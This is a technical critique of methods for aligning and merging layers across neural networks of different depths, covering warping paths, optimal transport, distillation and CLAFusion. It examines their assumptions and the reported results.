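*Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* combines a warping path with a penalty on non-diagonal moves. Its method, H-GRAMA, merges networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Both networks run on the same graph, and each node corresponds to one row of the activation matrices.

H-GRAMA's CKA scores compare the layers' pre-activations, which are the values a layer produces before applying its nonlinear function. The layer numbers run from 0 for the input to L_A in network A and L_B in network B. The path must start at the two inputs and end at the two last layers. Its total score up to layer i of A and layer j of B is

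T(i, j) = S(i, j) + max{ T(i − 1, j − 1), T(i − 1, j) − γδ(i, j), T(i, j − 1) − γδ(i, j) }

where S(i, j) is the similarity of the two layers and δ(i, j) = |i/L_A − j/L_B| is the difference between their relative depths. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. A diagonal move is free, while any other move costs more the further its destination lies from equal relative depth.

After backtracking, H-GRAMA keeps only the diagonal moves as matches. Layer 2 of one network matches layer 3 of the other, for example, only if the path enters their cell diagonally. The resulting alignment preserves layer order and gives each layer at most one partner. This suits the merging step, which computes a single map between the neurons of each matched pair.

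H-GRAMA thus adds the value of every cell on its path, as in DTW, but treats non-diagonal moves as gaps, as in Needleman–Wunsch, and this combination causes a problem.

### Why a sum of similarities favours longer paths

When each cost is 1 minus a similarity, the total cost of a set of matches is the number of matches minus their total similarity. One-to-one alignments that match every layer of B all contain the same number of matches, so minimizing cost and maximizing similarity give the same answer.

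This equivalence does not hold for warping paths, because they vary in length. In the running example, a path has between five and seven cells. Minimizing cost discourages extra cells, while maximizing similarity favors them, since CKA is never negative.

Consider two networks with one layer each after the input, and these similarities:

| | Input of B | Layer 1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| **Input of A** | 1 | .5 |
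| **Layer 1 of A** | .5 | .9 |

The direct path moves diagonally and scores 1 + .9 = 1.9. A detour through one of the .5 cells scores 1 + .5 + .9 − γ = 2.4 − γ. It incurs the penalty only once, because δ is 1 at the .5 cell and 0 at the final corner. If γ is below .5, the detour scores higher. Because the detour contains no diagonal move, H-GRAMA then discards the match between two layers with a similarity of .9, unless the program separately restores the anchored pair.

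The same thing happens in larger networks, because without a penalty, replacing a diagonal move with two non-diagonal ones never lowers the total. In the running example, the path with the highest total similarity is B1–A1, B1–A2, B2–A2, B2–A3, B3–A3, B3–A4, B3–A5. It scores 5.28, compared with 4.08 for the DTW path, but has no diagonal moves, so H-GRAMA's rule would extract no matches from it.

H-GRAMA may lose good matches this way, depending on γ. The paper states that γ is positive but doesn't report the value used, so readers can't tell whether this happened in the published alignments. The experiments in its main table merge networks of two or three layers, and none of its ablations changes the alignment step.

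A γ large enough to prevent the detours would come close to forcing layers to match by relative depth. For two networks with L layers each after the input, a cell next to the diagonal has a δ of 1/L, so the direct path scores higher than a one-cell detour only if γ is more than L times the similarity in that cell. With two layers and a similarity of .5, γ must exceed 1. With 32 layers and a similarity of .9, which is plausible for adjacent layers of deep networks, it must exceed 28.8. The penalty for a non-diagonal move to a cell a quarter of the depth off the diagonal would then be more than 7.2, while no cell can add more than 1.

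Even a weaker γ pulls the alignment toward equal relative depth, because δ is defined as the distance from it. H-GRAMA's alignments therefore agree with relative depth partly by construction.

The penalty also does not guarantee that the two last layers are matched, because a move into the final corner carries no penalty, whatever its direction. If one network has two layers and the other three, a path can match layer 1 to layer 1 and layer 2 to layer 2, then step sideways into the corner. This leaves the deeper network's last layer unmatched, even though the anchor was supposed to match it to the other network's last layer.

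One simple remedy is to run the recurrence on costs, as DTW does. In the small case, the direct path then has a total cost of .1 and the detour .6, before any penalty. But minimizing cost has the opposite bias. It can favor a diagonal move even where the match is mediocre, because the path then includes one fewer cell.

Another remedy is to count a cell twice when the path enters it diagonally. Every path then has the same total weight, so minimizing cost and maximizing similarity again select the same path. The direct path in the small case scores 1 + 2 × .9 = 2.8 and beats the detour for any γ. In the running example, this version still returns the DTW path. But if non-diagonal moves count as gaps, it makes more sense to follow Needleman–Wunsch and add similarity only for diagonal moves.

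### Other uses of time warping

Time warping over layers appears to be rare. The clearest example for language models is *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024), which compares 43 models from ten families. For each layer, it estimates how much each of 12 linguistic features, such as the type of relative clause, affects which sentences the layer represents as similar. This gives each model a sequence of feature profiles, one per layer, and DTW measures the distance between two such sequences.

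They chose DTW because the models have different numbers of layers, and because even equally deep models may develop the same features at different depths. They normalized the distances to reduce the effect of depth, since a path through two deep networks has more cells and so accumulates a larger total distance. A model's family and release date predicted the distances best, and its depth contributed less.

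Jalouzot and colleagues use the alignment to measure the distance between models, not to establish which layers correspond. Warping is meant to ignore some of the differences between models. If two models go through the same sequence of profiles, but one has more layers in the early stages and the other has more in the late ones, their DTW distance can be close to zero.

Elsewhere, DTW usually aligns sequences other than layers. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) uses it to match stretches of speech to words of text, then pairs layers by greedy matching. It also reports the share of adjacent speech layers matched to the same text layer, which would be a useful statistic for warping paths too. *DWA-KD* (2026) uses DTW in distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". Here DTW aligns token positions, because the two models split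 the same text into different tokens.

Distillation methods mostly match layers by rules simpler than a warping path, although distillation seems a natural use for layer alignment because the student often has fewer layers than the teacher. *Teaching Audio Models to Reason* (2025) matches layers by relative depth, and *DQ-Whisper* (2023) offers a greedy rule that matches each student layer to the teacher layer with the smallest squared error. One possible reason for using simpler rules is that a warping path can give a student layer several teacher layers to imitate without specifying how much weight each should have. *Distiller* (2021) compared two fixed rules and a many-to-many mapping that assigns these weights using a form of optimal transport.

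## Soft matching by optimal transport

Optimal transport computes a transport plan, a table with one non-negative weight for each pair of layers. Unlike a warping path, the plan gives each match a weight and need not preserve the order of the layers, so matches may cross if that lowers the total cost.

### The layer-level problem

Suppose that one network has L layers and the other has M. Let C(l, m) be the cost of matching layer l of the first network to layer m of the second, and P(l, m) the weight of that match. The problem is to choose the weights so that the sum of P(l, m) × C(l, m) over all pairs is as small as possible, subject to three conditions:

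- no weight is negative
- each row of P adds up to 1/L
- each column of P adds up to 1/M

The row and column totals are called the marginals. They make the weights add up to 1, so the sum is an average cost per match. They are also uniform, which makes all layers of the same network count equally. Shah and Khosla, who developed the main method of this kind, chose these totals to avoid the lopsided results of greedy matching.

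When the depths are equal, some one-to-one matching is always optimal. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any plan with these totals is a weighted average of one-to-one matchings, so its transport cost cannot be lower than the lowest cost among those matchings. The problem is then an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves.

When the depths differ, each layer of the shallower network must split its weight among more than one layer of the deeper network, because it has a weight of 1/L and each deeper-network layer can take only 1/M. In the running example, each layer of B must give 5/15 and each layer of A must receive 3/15, so every layer of B needs at least two partners. With 32 and 80 layers, as in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, every layer of the shallower model needs at least three. These minimums hold for any cost matrix, including a random one.

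The cheapest plan for the running example, in fifteenths, is:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B2** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **B3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Its average cost is 4.16/15, or about .28. A3 goes entirely to B2, although it resembles B3 much more (.75 against .50). Dynamic time warping and greedy matching from A both matched A3 to B3. Here B3 has no room for A3, because A4 and A5 together have more weight than B3 can take. Moving a unit of A3 to B3 would lower the total cost by .25, but a unit of A4 would then have to move to B2, which would raise it by .35.

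### Multi-Level Optimal Transport

Shah and Khosla's method, Multi-Level Optimal Transport (MOT), uses transport twice. The inner level compares two layers by matching their neurons. The cost of matching two neurons is their correlation distance, 1 minus the correlation between their outputs over the inputs. All neurons in a layer have equal weight, and a neuron's weight can be split among several matches when the layers have different widths. The entry C(l, m) is the lowest average cost of matching layers l and m. The outer level then uses these entries to solve the layer-level problem.

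MOT therefore replaces CKA with a measure that depends on individual neurons. Rotating a layer's activations changes MOT's costs, though Shah and Khosla also offer a rotation-invariant variant.

An alignment is evaluated by how well it reconstructs one network's activations from the other's. For each layer of the first network, MOT takes the activations of all layers of the second, converts them with the neuron-level plans, and adds them up with the weights in P. The score is the correlation between a neuron's true and reconstructed outputs on inputs not used in the fitting, averaged over the neurons of a layer and then over layers. The plan is the same whichever network comes first, but the score can differ because it only measures how well the first network can be reconstructed from the second.

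The inner level, which matches neurons, takes up nearly all of the running time, which is O(L²n³ log n) for two networks with L layers of n neurons each. Comparing a 32-layer model with an 80-layer one requires solving 2,560 neuron-matching problems, and doubling the width makes each of them take more than eight times as long. Using only some of the neurons saves time. When Shah and Khosla did this with random subsets of one model's neurons, the reconstruction score fell gradually.

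### Results on language models

Shah and Khosla compared four language models, two from Llama-3.2 and two from Qwen-2.5. They ran 2,552 prompts through each model, averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, and held out 20% of the data for the reconstruction test.

They included three controls. "Permuted" shuffles the rows of the layer plan, so each layer receives another layer's partners, but keeps the best neuron matching for each resulting pair of layers. "Strongest only" keeps only each layer's largest-weight partner in MOT's plan. "Pairwise" is greedy matching on the inner costs.

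| | MOT | Permuted | Strongest only | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 1B – Llama 3B** | .558 | .510 | .502 | .505 |
| **Qwen 0.5B – Qwen 3B** | .510 | .494 | .467 | .477 |
| **Qwen 0.5B – Llama 1B** | .522 | .500 | .502 | .511 |
| **Qwen 0.5B – Llama 3B** | .531 | .513 | .498 | .524 |
| **Llama 1B – Qwen 3B** | .432 | .411 | .345 | .380 |
| **Llama 3B – Qwen 3B** | .383 | .374 | .338 | .346 |

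MOT has the highest score in every row. Shah and Khosla attribute this to its global consistency and its ability to spread a layer over several partners.

The permuted control suggests that most of MOT's advantage over pairwise matching comes from spreading each match over several layers. The control beats pairwise matching in four of the six pairs even though its layer assignments are random, probably because it still blends several layers. A blend of several mediocre predictions often correlates better with the truth than one good prediction does. When MOT is restricted to its strongest partner, it falls below pairwise matching in all six pairs.

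The difference between MOT and the permuted control is therefore the fairest estimate of what the choice of layers contributes. It ranges from .009 to .048 and averages about .02. The advantage is real but small, and Shah and Khosla don't report how much these scores vary between repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

A method can also achieve a high reconstruction score without aligning the layers sensibly. Pairwise linear regression scored between .694 and .848 on the same six pairs, far above MOT, but Shah and Khosla found no orderly correspondence between layers in the regression's matches. The score mostly measures how flexible the map between neurons is, so it is a poor test of whether an algorithm has matched the right layers.

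### Results on visual cortex

For the second test, Shah and Khosla used brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images. Seven regions of the visual cortex took the place of layers, and voxels, the small volumes of tissue that a scanner measures, took the place of neurons. Unlike with the language models, the correspondence is known in advance, because a region in one person's brain should match the same region in another's.

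For subjects A and B, MOT scored .244, pairwise matching .245 and the permuted control .135. In all six pairs, MOT never beats pairwise matching, and shuffling the regions lowers the score by about 40% or more. The score here depends on matching the right regions, so the weak effect of shuffling in the language models is not a general defect of the method. Transport between all voxels at once scored only .184 for A and B, probably because it ignores the region boundaries, which rule out many spurious matches.

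Shah and Khosla focus more on the plans themselves, which they measure with a "hierarchy" score. The score is 1 minus the average difference in relative depth between matched layers, weighted by the plan. MOT scored 1.00 for all six pairs of subjects, which means that every region matched its counterpart, even though the algorithm had no information about which regions belonged together.

The contrast with greedy matching is smaller than they suggest. They write that greedy pairwise matching does not produce such structured mappings for any pair of subjects, but its hierarchy score is .98 for four pairs and .93 for the other two. With seven regions, matching a single region to its neighbour in the list lowers the score by (1/6)/7, or .024, so a score of .98 means that greedy matching got six of the seven regions right.

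### Only one balanced plan has no crossings

The brain regions come in equal numbers, so the uniform totals allow any one-to-one matching. For networks of unequal depth, the totals restrict the matching much more, which directly affects what an MOT plan can show.

Two matches cross when an earlier layer of B has weight on a later layer of A while a later layer of B has weight on an earlier layer of A. Suppose a plan for the running example has no crossings. A1 must receive 3 fifteenths. If any of this came from B2 or B3, B1 would have to place more than 2 of its 5 fifteenths on later layers of A, and those matches would cross. So A1 receives everything from B1. By the same reasoning, B1's remaining 2 fifteenths go to A2, A2's last fifteenth comes from B2, and each remaining entry is determined in turn, down to the bottom right corner.

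This procedure is the northwest-corner rule. It starts at the top left of the table, places as much weight there as the row and column totals allow, and moves to the next row or column when the current one is full. *A new look at departure time choice equilibrium models with heterogeneous users* (2020) points out that the rule does not use the cost matrix.

With uniform totals, the only balanced plan without crossings is a soft version of matching by relative depth. If each network is drawn as a line of length 1 and divided into equal segments, one per layer, the weight of each match is the length over which the two layers' segments overlap. B2 runs from 5/15 to 10/15, which covers the last fifteenth of A2, all of A3 and the first fifteenth of A4. Its row in the plan, in fifteenths, is therefore (0, 1, 3, 1, 0).

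This plan is also the cheapest one whenever the cost matrix satisfies the Monge condition. For any two layers i < i′ of B and j < j′ of A, the condition requires

C(i, j) + C(i′, j′) ≤ C(i, j′) + C(i′, j)

In words, matching two pairs of layers in order never has a higher total cost than matching them crosswise, so we can undo any crossing without raising the total. *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) traces the idea to Gaspard Monge's observation that the routes of two loads should not intersect. *Revisiting transportation problems under Monge costs* (2026) explains that the result holds for any marginals.

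It is enough to check the condition on blocks of two adjacent rows and two adjacent columns. The running example has eight such blocks, and all satisfy it. The block closest to failing is B2 and B3 with A4 and A5, where matching in order costs .55 + .22 = .77 and crossing costs .60 + .20 = .80. Since every inequality is strict, the plan shown earlier is the only optimal one.

The similarities then have no further influence on the plan. For example, raising the similarity of A3 and B3 from .75 to .84 would make A3 the best partner for B3, but the condition would still hold and all of A3's weight would stay on B2. Any other pair of a three-layer and a five-layer network whose costs satisfy the condition would get the same table.

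Real cost matrices are noisy and rarely satisfy every Monge inequality. Luo and Yang (2026), in *From Cone Geometry to Monge Structure*, prove that if changing each entry by at most δ would make the matrix Monge, then the northwest-corner plan costs at most 2δ more than the optimum. If δ is .02, for instance, the average cost of the relative-depth overlap is within .04 of the optimum. This suggests that any report of a balanced plan should give the cost of the relative-depth overlap next to the optimal cost, which is an easy check. Shah and Khosla's baselines do not include it.

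### The order is a finding, but the even spread is not

Shah and Khosla report that in their transport plans for language models, early layers match early layers and deep layers match deep ones. They also report that a single layer of a shallow model spreads its weight over several consecutive layers of a deeper one, and they take this as a sign that extra depth breaks a computation into more steps. They say these patterns emerge "without being imposed".

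This is fair as far as the order of the layers is concerned, because nothing in the transport problem favours the diagonal. If the second network performed the same steps in reverse order, the plan would run from the top right to the bottom left. An order-preserving algorithm would have returned an ordered alignment in either case.

The hierarchy scores support an approximate order. They are .96 and .93 for the two pairs of language models within a family, and between .83 and .86 for the four pairs across families. A plan that spread each layer evenly over all layers of the other network would score about .65.

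The lower scores also show that these plans contain crossings. In the relative-depth overlap, matched layers never differ in relative depth by more than 1/(L − 1), where L is the depth of the shallower network. The shallowest of the four models has 16 layers, so a plan without crossings would score above .93. The four plans across families score well below that, so they follow the diagonal only roughly, and their cost matrices cannot satisfy the Monge condition.

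The transport plan's row and column totals alone force each layer of the shallower model to match several layers of the deeper one, and if the plan is roughly in order, those layers must be roughly consecutive. The plan would therefore look the same even if the deeper network used its extra layers in a completely different way.

As an extreme example, suppose that A1 is an exact copy of B1, A2 is an exact copy of B2, and A3, A4 and A5 are all copies of B3. Let the cost be 0 for matching a layer with its copy and 1 for every other pair. All of A's extra depth is at the end, and time warping finds this at a total cost of 0. A balanced plan can place at most 3/15 of the weight on B1–A1, 3/15 on B2–A2 and 5/15 on B3 and its copies. The remaining 4/15, more than a quarter of the weight, must go to pairs of layers that have nothing in common. Someone reading the plan would wrongly conclude that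 B1 and B2 are each spread over several layers of A.

Uniform totals can also hide a difference between equally deep networks, such as the one that time warping revealed between P and Q in the earlier example. Balanced transport has to match their layers one-to-one, and its lowest-cost plan pairs them by number. This plan matches P2 to Q2 at a cost of .50, although matching P2 to Q3 would cost only .10.

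So MOT's plans are decent evidence that these language models go through similar stages in a similar order, but they give no evidence of how many layers each stage takes. Learning that from a transport plan requires letting the totals vary.

### Learned totals in distillation

The best-known attempt to learn the totals comes from distillation. In *BERT-EMD*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained students with four or six layers to imitate BERT, a 12-layer language model. EMD stands for earth mover's distance, another name for the lowest transport cost. The cost of matching two layers is the mean squared difference between their attention patterns or their activations. The student learns by reducing the total transport cost.

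The layer weights start out uniform. After each batch of training data, BERT-EMD computes each layer's transport cost per unit of weight and shifts weight towards the layers where this cost is lowest. The new weights are the marginals for the next batch. The aim is to bring teacher and student as close together as possible.

This removes the uniform totals, but the new weights reflect how easily each layer can be matched, not how much of the computation it performs. The update can also add to the distortion in the starting plan. In the running example, A3 has the highest transport cost, .50 per unit, only because the uniform totals forced it onto B2, a poor match by similarity. One update with the BERT-EMD formula, at a softmax temperature of 10, would therefore cut A3's weight from .20 to about .13 and raise A1's to about .38.

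Li and colleagues compared their students with TinyBERT, which matches student layers to evenly spaced teacher layers, on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. They retrained TinyBERT without its data augmentation. BERT-EMD averaged 74.66 with four layers and 80.00 with six, compared with 73.51 and 78.77 for TinyBERT. On the four tasks they checked, keeping the weights uniform lowered scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points, and replacing transport with a plain squared error between layers lowered them by 0.5 to 2.1.

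The transport plans differed by task. On MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, most of the weight lay near the diagonal, much as in TinyBERT's fixed rule. On RTE, a much smaller test of the same kind, the plan spread each student layer's weight over teacher layers at all depths. Li and colleagues conclude that different tasks need different teacher layers. But the student changes throughout training to fit the teacher layers it is matched with, so the plan does not describe a correspondence between two finished networks.

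Better students are weak evidence for a better alignment anyway, as a later experiment shows. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled 12-layer teachers into three-layer students with deliberately bad layer matches. These are the accuracies on MNLI, for students that started from random weights and for students that started from copies of teacher layers:

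| Matching | Random start | Copied start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Evenly spaced, in order | 72.5 | 79.7 |
| Evenly spaced, reversed | 69.3 | 79.2 |
| Evenly spaced, shuffled | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| All to the middle teacher layer | 74.0 | 79.4 |

Matching layers clearly helps here, but the choice of layers makes little difference for students that start with copied weights. With random weights it matters more, but the best result comes from matching every student layer to the same teacher layer, which does not align the layers at all. Yu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The directions from a student layer to different teacher layers mostly form acute angles with each other, so matching to any teacher layer moves the student in roughly the same direction.

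They did not test transport, but BERT-EMD leads TinyBERT by a little over one point, and matchings chosen without regard to which layers correspond can differ in score by that much.

However, *CompoDistill* (2025), which distils models that handle both images and text, found that the matching strategy did make a difference. Matching groups of layers worked better than matching evenly spaced layers or using a greedy rule that keeps the layers in order. But *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) found that adding a hidden-layer match to ordinary distillation only equalled ordinary distillation alone. If matching layers doesn't improve the result, the result can't be used to judge which match is right.

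### Partial and unbalanced matching

Another option is to relax the totals instead of learning them, by keeping the totals of A's layers fixed but letting B's layers receive any amount. Each layer of A then puts all its weight on its most similar layer of B, which is greedy matching from A. In the running example, B1, B2 and B3 receive 3, 3 and 9 fifteenths, and the matching agrees with the time-warping path. This time the uneven split comes from the similarity matrix, so a different matrix could produce a different split. The drawback is that all the layers of A could end up matched to a single layer of B.

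Unbalanced transport lies between these extremes. It replaces the fixed totals with a penalty for departing from them. A large penalty gives the balanced plan, while with a small one the similarities determine the matching. The result therefore depends on the chosen penalty, as it does with gap penalties.

In *Neural Architecture Search with Bayesian Optimisation and Optimal Transport*, Kandasamy, Neiswanger and colleagues (2018) used partial matching to measure the distance between two network designs. Their distance, OTMANN, gives each layer a mass equal to the amount of computation it does, calculated as its number of units times the number of incoming units. For example, a layer with 32 filters and 32 incoming channels has a mass of 1,024. The input and output layers, which compute nothing, each get a tenth of the total mass of the layers that process data.

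OTMANN may leave mass unmatched in either network, with a penalty of 1 per unit. Matching a unit removes it from the unmatched mass of both networks, so a match reduces the total penalty if its own mismatch penalty is less than 2. Similarly, an alignment with gap penalty g accepts matches with a penalty of up to 2g. The mismatch penalty depends on the layers' types and positions in the network. For example, it is small for two convolutional layers with different filter sizes, but a convolutional layer can never match a fully connected one.

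These masses do not have to add up to the same total in both networks, so layers no longer have to split just because the depths differ. If all the layers are equally large, a layer of one network can match a single layer of the other completely, and the deeper network's surplus mass stays unmatched. However, OTMANN compares designs and ignores what the networks have learned, so it does not show whether partial matching finds better correspondences between trained layers. Applying partial matching to a table of activation similarities would be a natural next experiment.

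### Entropic smoothing

Many programs solve a slightly different transport problem, which favours spread-out plans by subtracting η times the plan's entropy from its cost. Entropy measures how evenly the weight is distributed. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version quickly. It starts from a table with entries exp(−C(l, m)/η) and rescales the rows and columns in turn until both have the right totals.

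A very small η gives nearly the ordinary plan, while a very large one gives every pair of layers almost the same weight. In the running example, an η of .1 sends roughly 47% of A3's weight to B2, 35% to B3 and 18% to B1. This restores the match between A3 and B3, but it also matches A3 with B1, even though their similarity is only .30. Smoothing spreads the weight over more pairs but leaves the totals uniform, which is the cause of the problem.

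In *Transport and Merge*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) use smoothed transport between both neurons and layers to move weights from language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters into models with about 1 billion. Like Shah and Khosla, they use the neuron-level transport cost as the cost of matching two layers. They compute one layer plan from each module's input activations and another from its output activations, then take the geometric mean of the two weights for each pair of layers. Where the two plans disagree, a layer's combined weights add up to less than 1/L, so a layer with an uncertain match receives somewhat less from the other model.

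The merged models mostly improved on the small originals. Cui and colleagues also compared them with fine-tuning and distillation, and varied the source model and the strength of the merge. None of these comparisons changes the layer plan, so the gains could come instead from the neuron matching or the choice of which neurons to replace. A run that replaces the computed plan with the relative-depth overlap would help show whether the computed plan contributes.

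### Matching without comparing layers across networks

All the methods so far need a cost for each pair of layers from different networks. Gromov–Wasserstein transport instead starts from the distances between items within each set. According to *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025), it compares the sets' internal structures, whereas ordinary transport compares individual points.

For layers, the tables would hold the distances D_B between the layers of B and the distances D_A between the layers of A. The algorithm would minimize the sum of

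(D_B(i, k) − D_A(j, l))² × P(i, j) × P(k, l)

over all choices of i and k in B and of j and l in A. *Wasserstein Barycenter-based Model Fusion and Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2022) gives this definition in a more general form. Two layers that are close together in B should then match layers that are close together in A. The two networks would not even need to receive the same inputs. The problem is harder to solve, because it multiplies weights by each other, and algorithms usually approach it through a series of ordinary transport problems that may stop short of the best plan.

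If the distance between two layers depends only on how many layers separate them, reversing a network leaves its table of distances unchanged. Matching B's first layer to A's last would then score exactly the same as matching the first layers to each other. Real networks are not perfectly symmetrical, but small irregularities might determine the direction of the alignment. The totals would also still be uniform unless someone changed them.

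Published work with Gromov–Wasserstein distance has compared individual layers rather than aligned whole networks. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) measures the similarity of two layers by matching their dimensions with this distance. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) applies it to pairs of layers within a single language model, using 256 text passages as the points. The distance was low where CKA was high, and it increased as the layers got further apart. These results make the distance a plausible way to fill in a cost matrix, but they are not yet evidence that Gromov–Wasserstein transport can align the layers of two networks.

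## From a layer alignment to a fused network

After aligning the layers of two networks, CLAFusion combines their weights in two steps. It first gives the networks the same number of layers, then applies OTFusion, which matches the neurons of corresponding layers and averages their weights. The quality of the fused network depends on these steps as well as on the alignment.

### Adding layers to the shallower network

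In the running example, the anchored alignment (1, 2, 5) leaves A3 and A4 unmatched. CLAFusion can insert two new layers between B2 and B3 so that both networks have five layers. The new layers must not change what B computes, so each uses an identity matrix as its weights. Every neuron then copies the corresponding neuron in the previous layer.

This works because each hidden layer in these networks ends with a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs of B2 have already passed through a ReLU, so none of them is negative and a second ReLU has no effect. If B2 outputs (3, 0, 5), the inserted layer also outputs (3, 0, 5), and B3 receives the same input as before. The idea comes from Net2Net, an earlier method for training a large network starting from a small trained one.

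The trick fails before the first hidden layer because normalized images usually contain negative values, which an inserted ReLU would turn into zeros. An alignment that leaves A1 unmatched needs a layer inserted there. The first anchor therefore prevents this failure in the balancing step, whether or not the two first layers are similar.

Convolutional networks need only small changes. In VGG networks, the filters of an inserted layer copy the image unchanged. In ResNets, CLAFusion inserts a block whose filters are all zero, so only the shortcut carries the signal.

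### Merging layers of the deeper network

The alternative is to remove A3 and A4. Without a ReLU between them, two consecutive layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ would be equivalent to a single layer with weights W₂W₁. For any one input, the ReLU acts like a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each neuron whose value it lets through and a 0 for each neuron it blocks:

W₂ ReLU(W₁x) = W₂DW₁x

D changes from input to input, but a merged layer needs one fixed matrix, so CLAFusion estimates D from sample inputs in one of three ways. It sets each entry to 1 if the neuron's pre-activations add up to at least zero, to 1 if at least half of them are positive, or to the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is active.

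These estimates can differ widely. Suppose a neuron has pre-activations of 4, −1, −1 and −1 on four inputs. The sum gives an entry of 1, which lets the three negative values through. The majority vote gives 0, which blocks the 4 as well as the negative values. The fraction is 0.25, which passes on a quarter of every value.

Merging therefore damages the deeper network. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy of a digit classifier with four hidden layers from 87.58% to 82.10% with the sum rule and to 86.05% with the fraction. The advantage of merging is that the fused network is shallower. Their merging method does not work for convolutional layers, so all their VGG and ResNet experiments add layers instead.

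### Matching neurons and averaging weights

Even when two networks have the same depth, averaging their weights directly can produce a useless network. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and outputs the first minus the second, which always equals x. A second network with the same neurons in the opposite order, and its output weights swapped to match, computes the same function. But each weight of 1 in one network is averaged with a weight of −1 in the other, so all the averages are zero and the fused network outputs 0 for every input.

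Swapping the two neurons of one network before averaging solves the problem. OTFusion finds such reorderings by optimal transport between neurons, much like the inner level of MOT. In the CLAFusion experiments, it compares neurons by their pre-activations on the same inputs. Reordering a layer's neurons means reordering the rows of its weight matrix and the columns of the next layer's. If the layers differ in width, the transport plan splits some neurons among several partners, so OTFusion blends rows and columns instead of just reordering them.

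FedMA does something similar with one-to-one matches between neurons. It comes from federated learning, where many devices train copies of a network on their own data and a server combines the copies. FedMA and OTFusion both require networks of equal depth, so CLAFusion has to balance the layers first.

OTFusion includes the inserted layers in the averaging. In the running example, it averages the trained weights of A3 and A4 with those of two layers that only copy their input. The alignment thus determines which of A's layers are diluted this way.

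### Results on image classifiers

The main CLAFusion experiment, from 2021, fused ResNet34 with ResNet18. Nguyen and colleagues trained both on the same images, from CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and from the harder Tiny-ImageNet. These are the average accuracies over five random seeds, in percent:

| | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
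| **Fused network, before fine-tuning** | 65.72 | 27.93 | 17.19 |
| **Fused network, fine-tuned** | 93.67 | 67.59 | 55.46 |
| **ResNet34 alone, fine-tuned** | 93.52 | 66.87 | 55.17 |
| **ResNet18 with added blocks, fine-tuned** | 93.24 | 66.48 | 53.94 |
| **ResNet34 from random weights** | 92.00 | 64.59 | 54.16 |
| **Ensemble of both networks** | 93.81 | 68.49 | 58.70 |

Fusion by itself loses much of the two original networks' accuracy, which was about 93% for both on CIFAR10. Fine-tuning for another 90 to 120 passes through the training data more than recovers the loss. The fused network then beats a fine-tuned ResNet34 by 0.15 to 0.72 points. This gain is small but probably real, since it appears for every seed on all three datasets. The ensemble, which averages the predictions of the two original networks, is still better everywhere but needs nearly 50% more memory and running time.

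Fusing more networks improved the final result. On CIFAR100, the fine-tuned accuracy rose to 68.92 with four networks and 69.40 with six. Before fine-tuning, however, accuracy fell from 27.93 with two networks to 8.47 with four and 4.39 with six, so higher accuracy before fine-tuning did not mean higher accuracy after it. This calls for caution in the comparisons that follow, because the largest differences between alignments also appear before fine-tuning.

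Nguyen and colleagues also fused a widened VGG13 teacher with a narrowed VGG11 student. The teacher has 33 million parameters, and the student and the fused network have about 3 million each. After fine-tuning on CIFAR10, the fused network scored 90.96%, compared with 89.89% for the student. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that CLAFusion could therefore be used to compress large networks.

But the student with added layers and no weights from the teacher reached 90.84%, so nearly all of the gain over the original student came from the extra depth, and only 0.12 points came from the teacher's weights. The three networks ranked in the same order when each was the starting point for distillation. The best results were 91.43% for the fused network, 91.24% for the deepened student and 90.98% for the original student.

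One experiment did produce a gain without retraining. Network A, with three hidden layers, was trained on all the handwritten 4s in the MNIST dataset and a tenth of the other digits. Network B, with four hidden layers, was trained on the remaining images. A scored 90.76% and B 87.58%. A weighted average of the two networks with a tenth of the weight on B scored 91.31%, while an equal average scored 76.23%. The layer alignment used only the number of neurons in each layer.

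### What the alignment contributed

To measure the effect of the alignment, one has to change it and leave everything else alone. Nguyen and colleagues did this for the ResNets on CIFAR10. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation over five seeds:

| Alignment | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same block number within each stage** | 62.43 ± 3.08 | 93.59 ± 0.18 |
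| **Random** | 64.04 ± 3.01 | 93.61 ± 0.12 |
| **CLAFusion without the last anchor** | 65.58 ± 2.61 | 93.60 ± 0.14 |
| **CLAFusion** | 65.72 ± 2.33 | 93.67 ± 0.07 |

Before fine-tuning, CLAFusion leads the same-number alignment by about one standard deviation and the random alignments by less than that, though the paper describes the lead as wide. After fine-tuning, all four alignments are within 0.08 points of each other.

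The last row also doesn't test the similarity matrix, because the anchors alone determine the ResNet alignment. It only shows the effect of matching the blocks at both ends of each stage.

In the ResNet experiments, CKA could affect the alignment only in the run without the last anchor, so only that run tests the value of measuring similarity. The first block of each stage was still fixed, but the second could be matched to any later block of ResNet34's stage, which leaves 2 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible alignments. If the random alignments came from the same 60, then choosing by CKA improved on chance by 1.54 points before fine-tuning and was 0.01 points worse after it.

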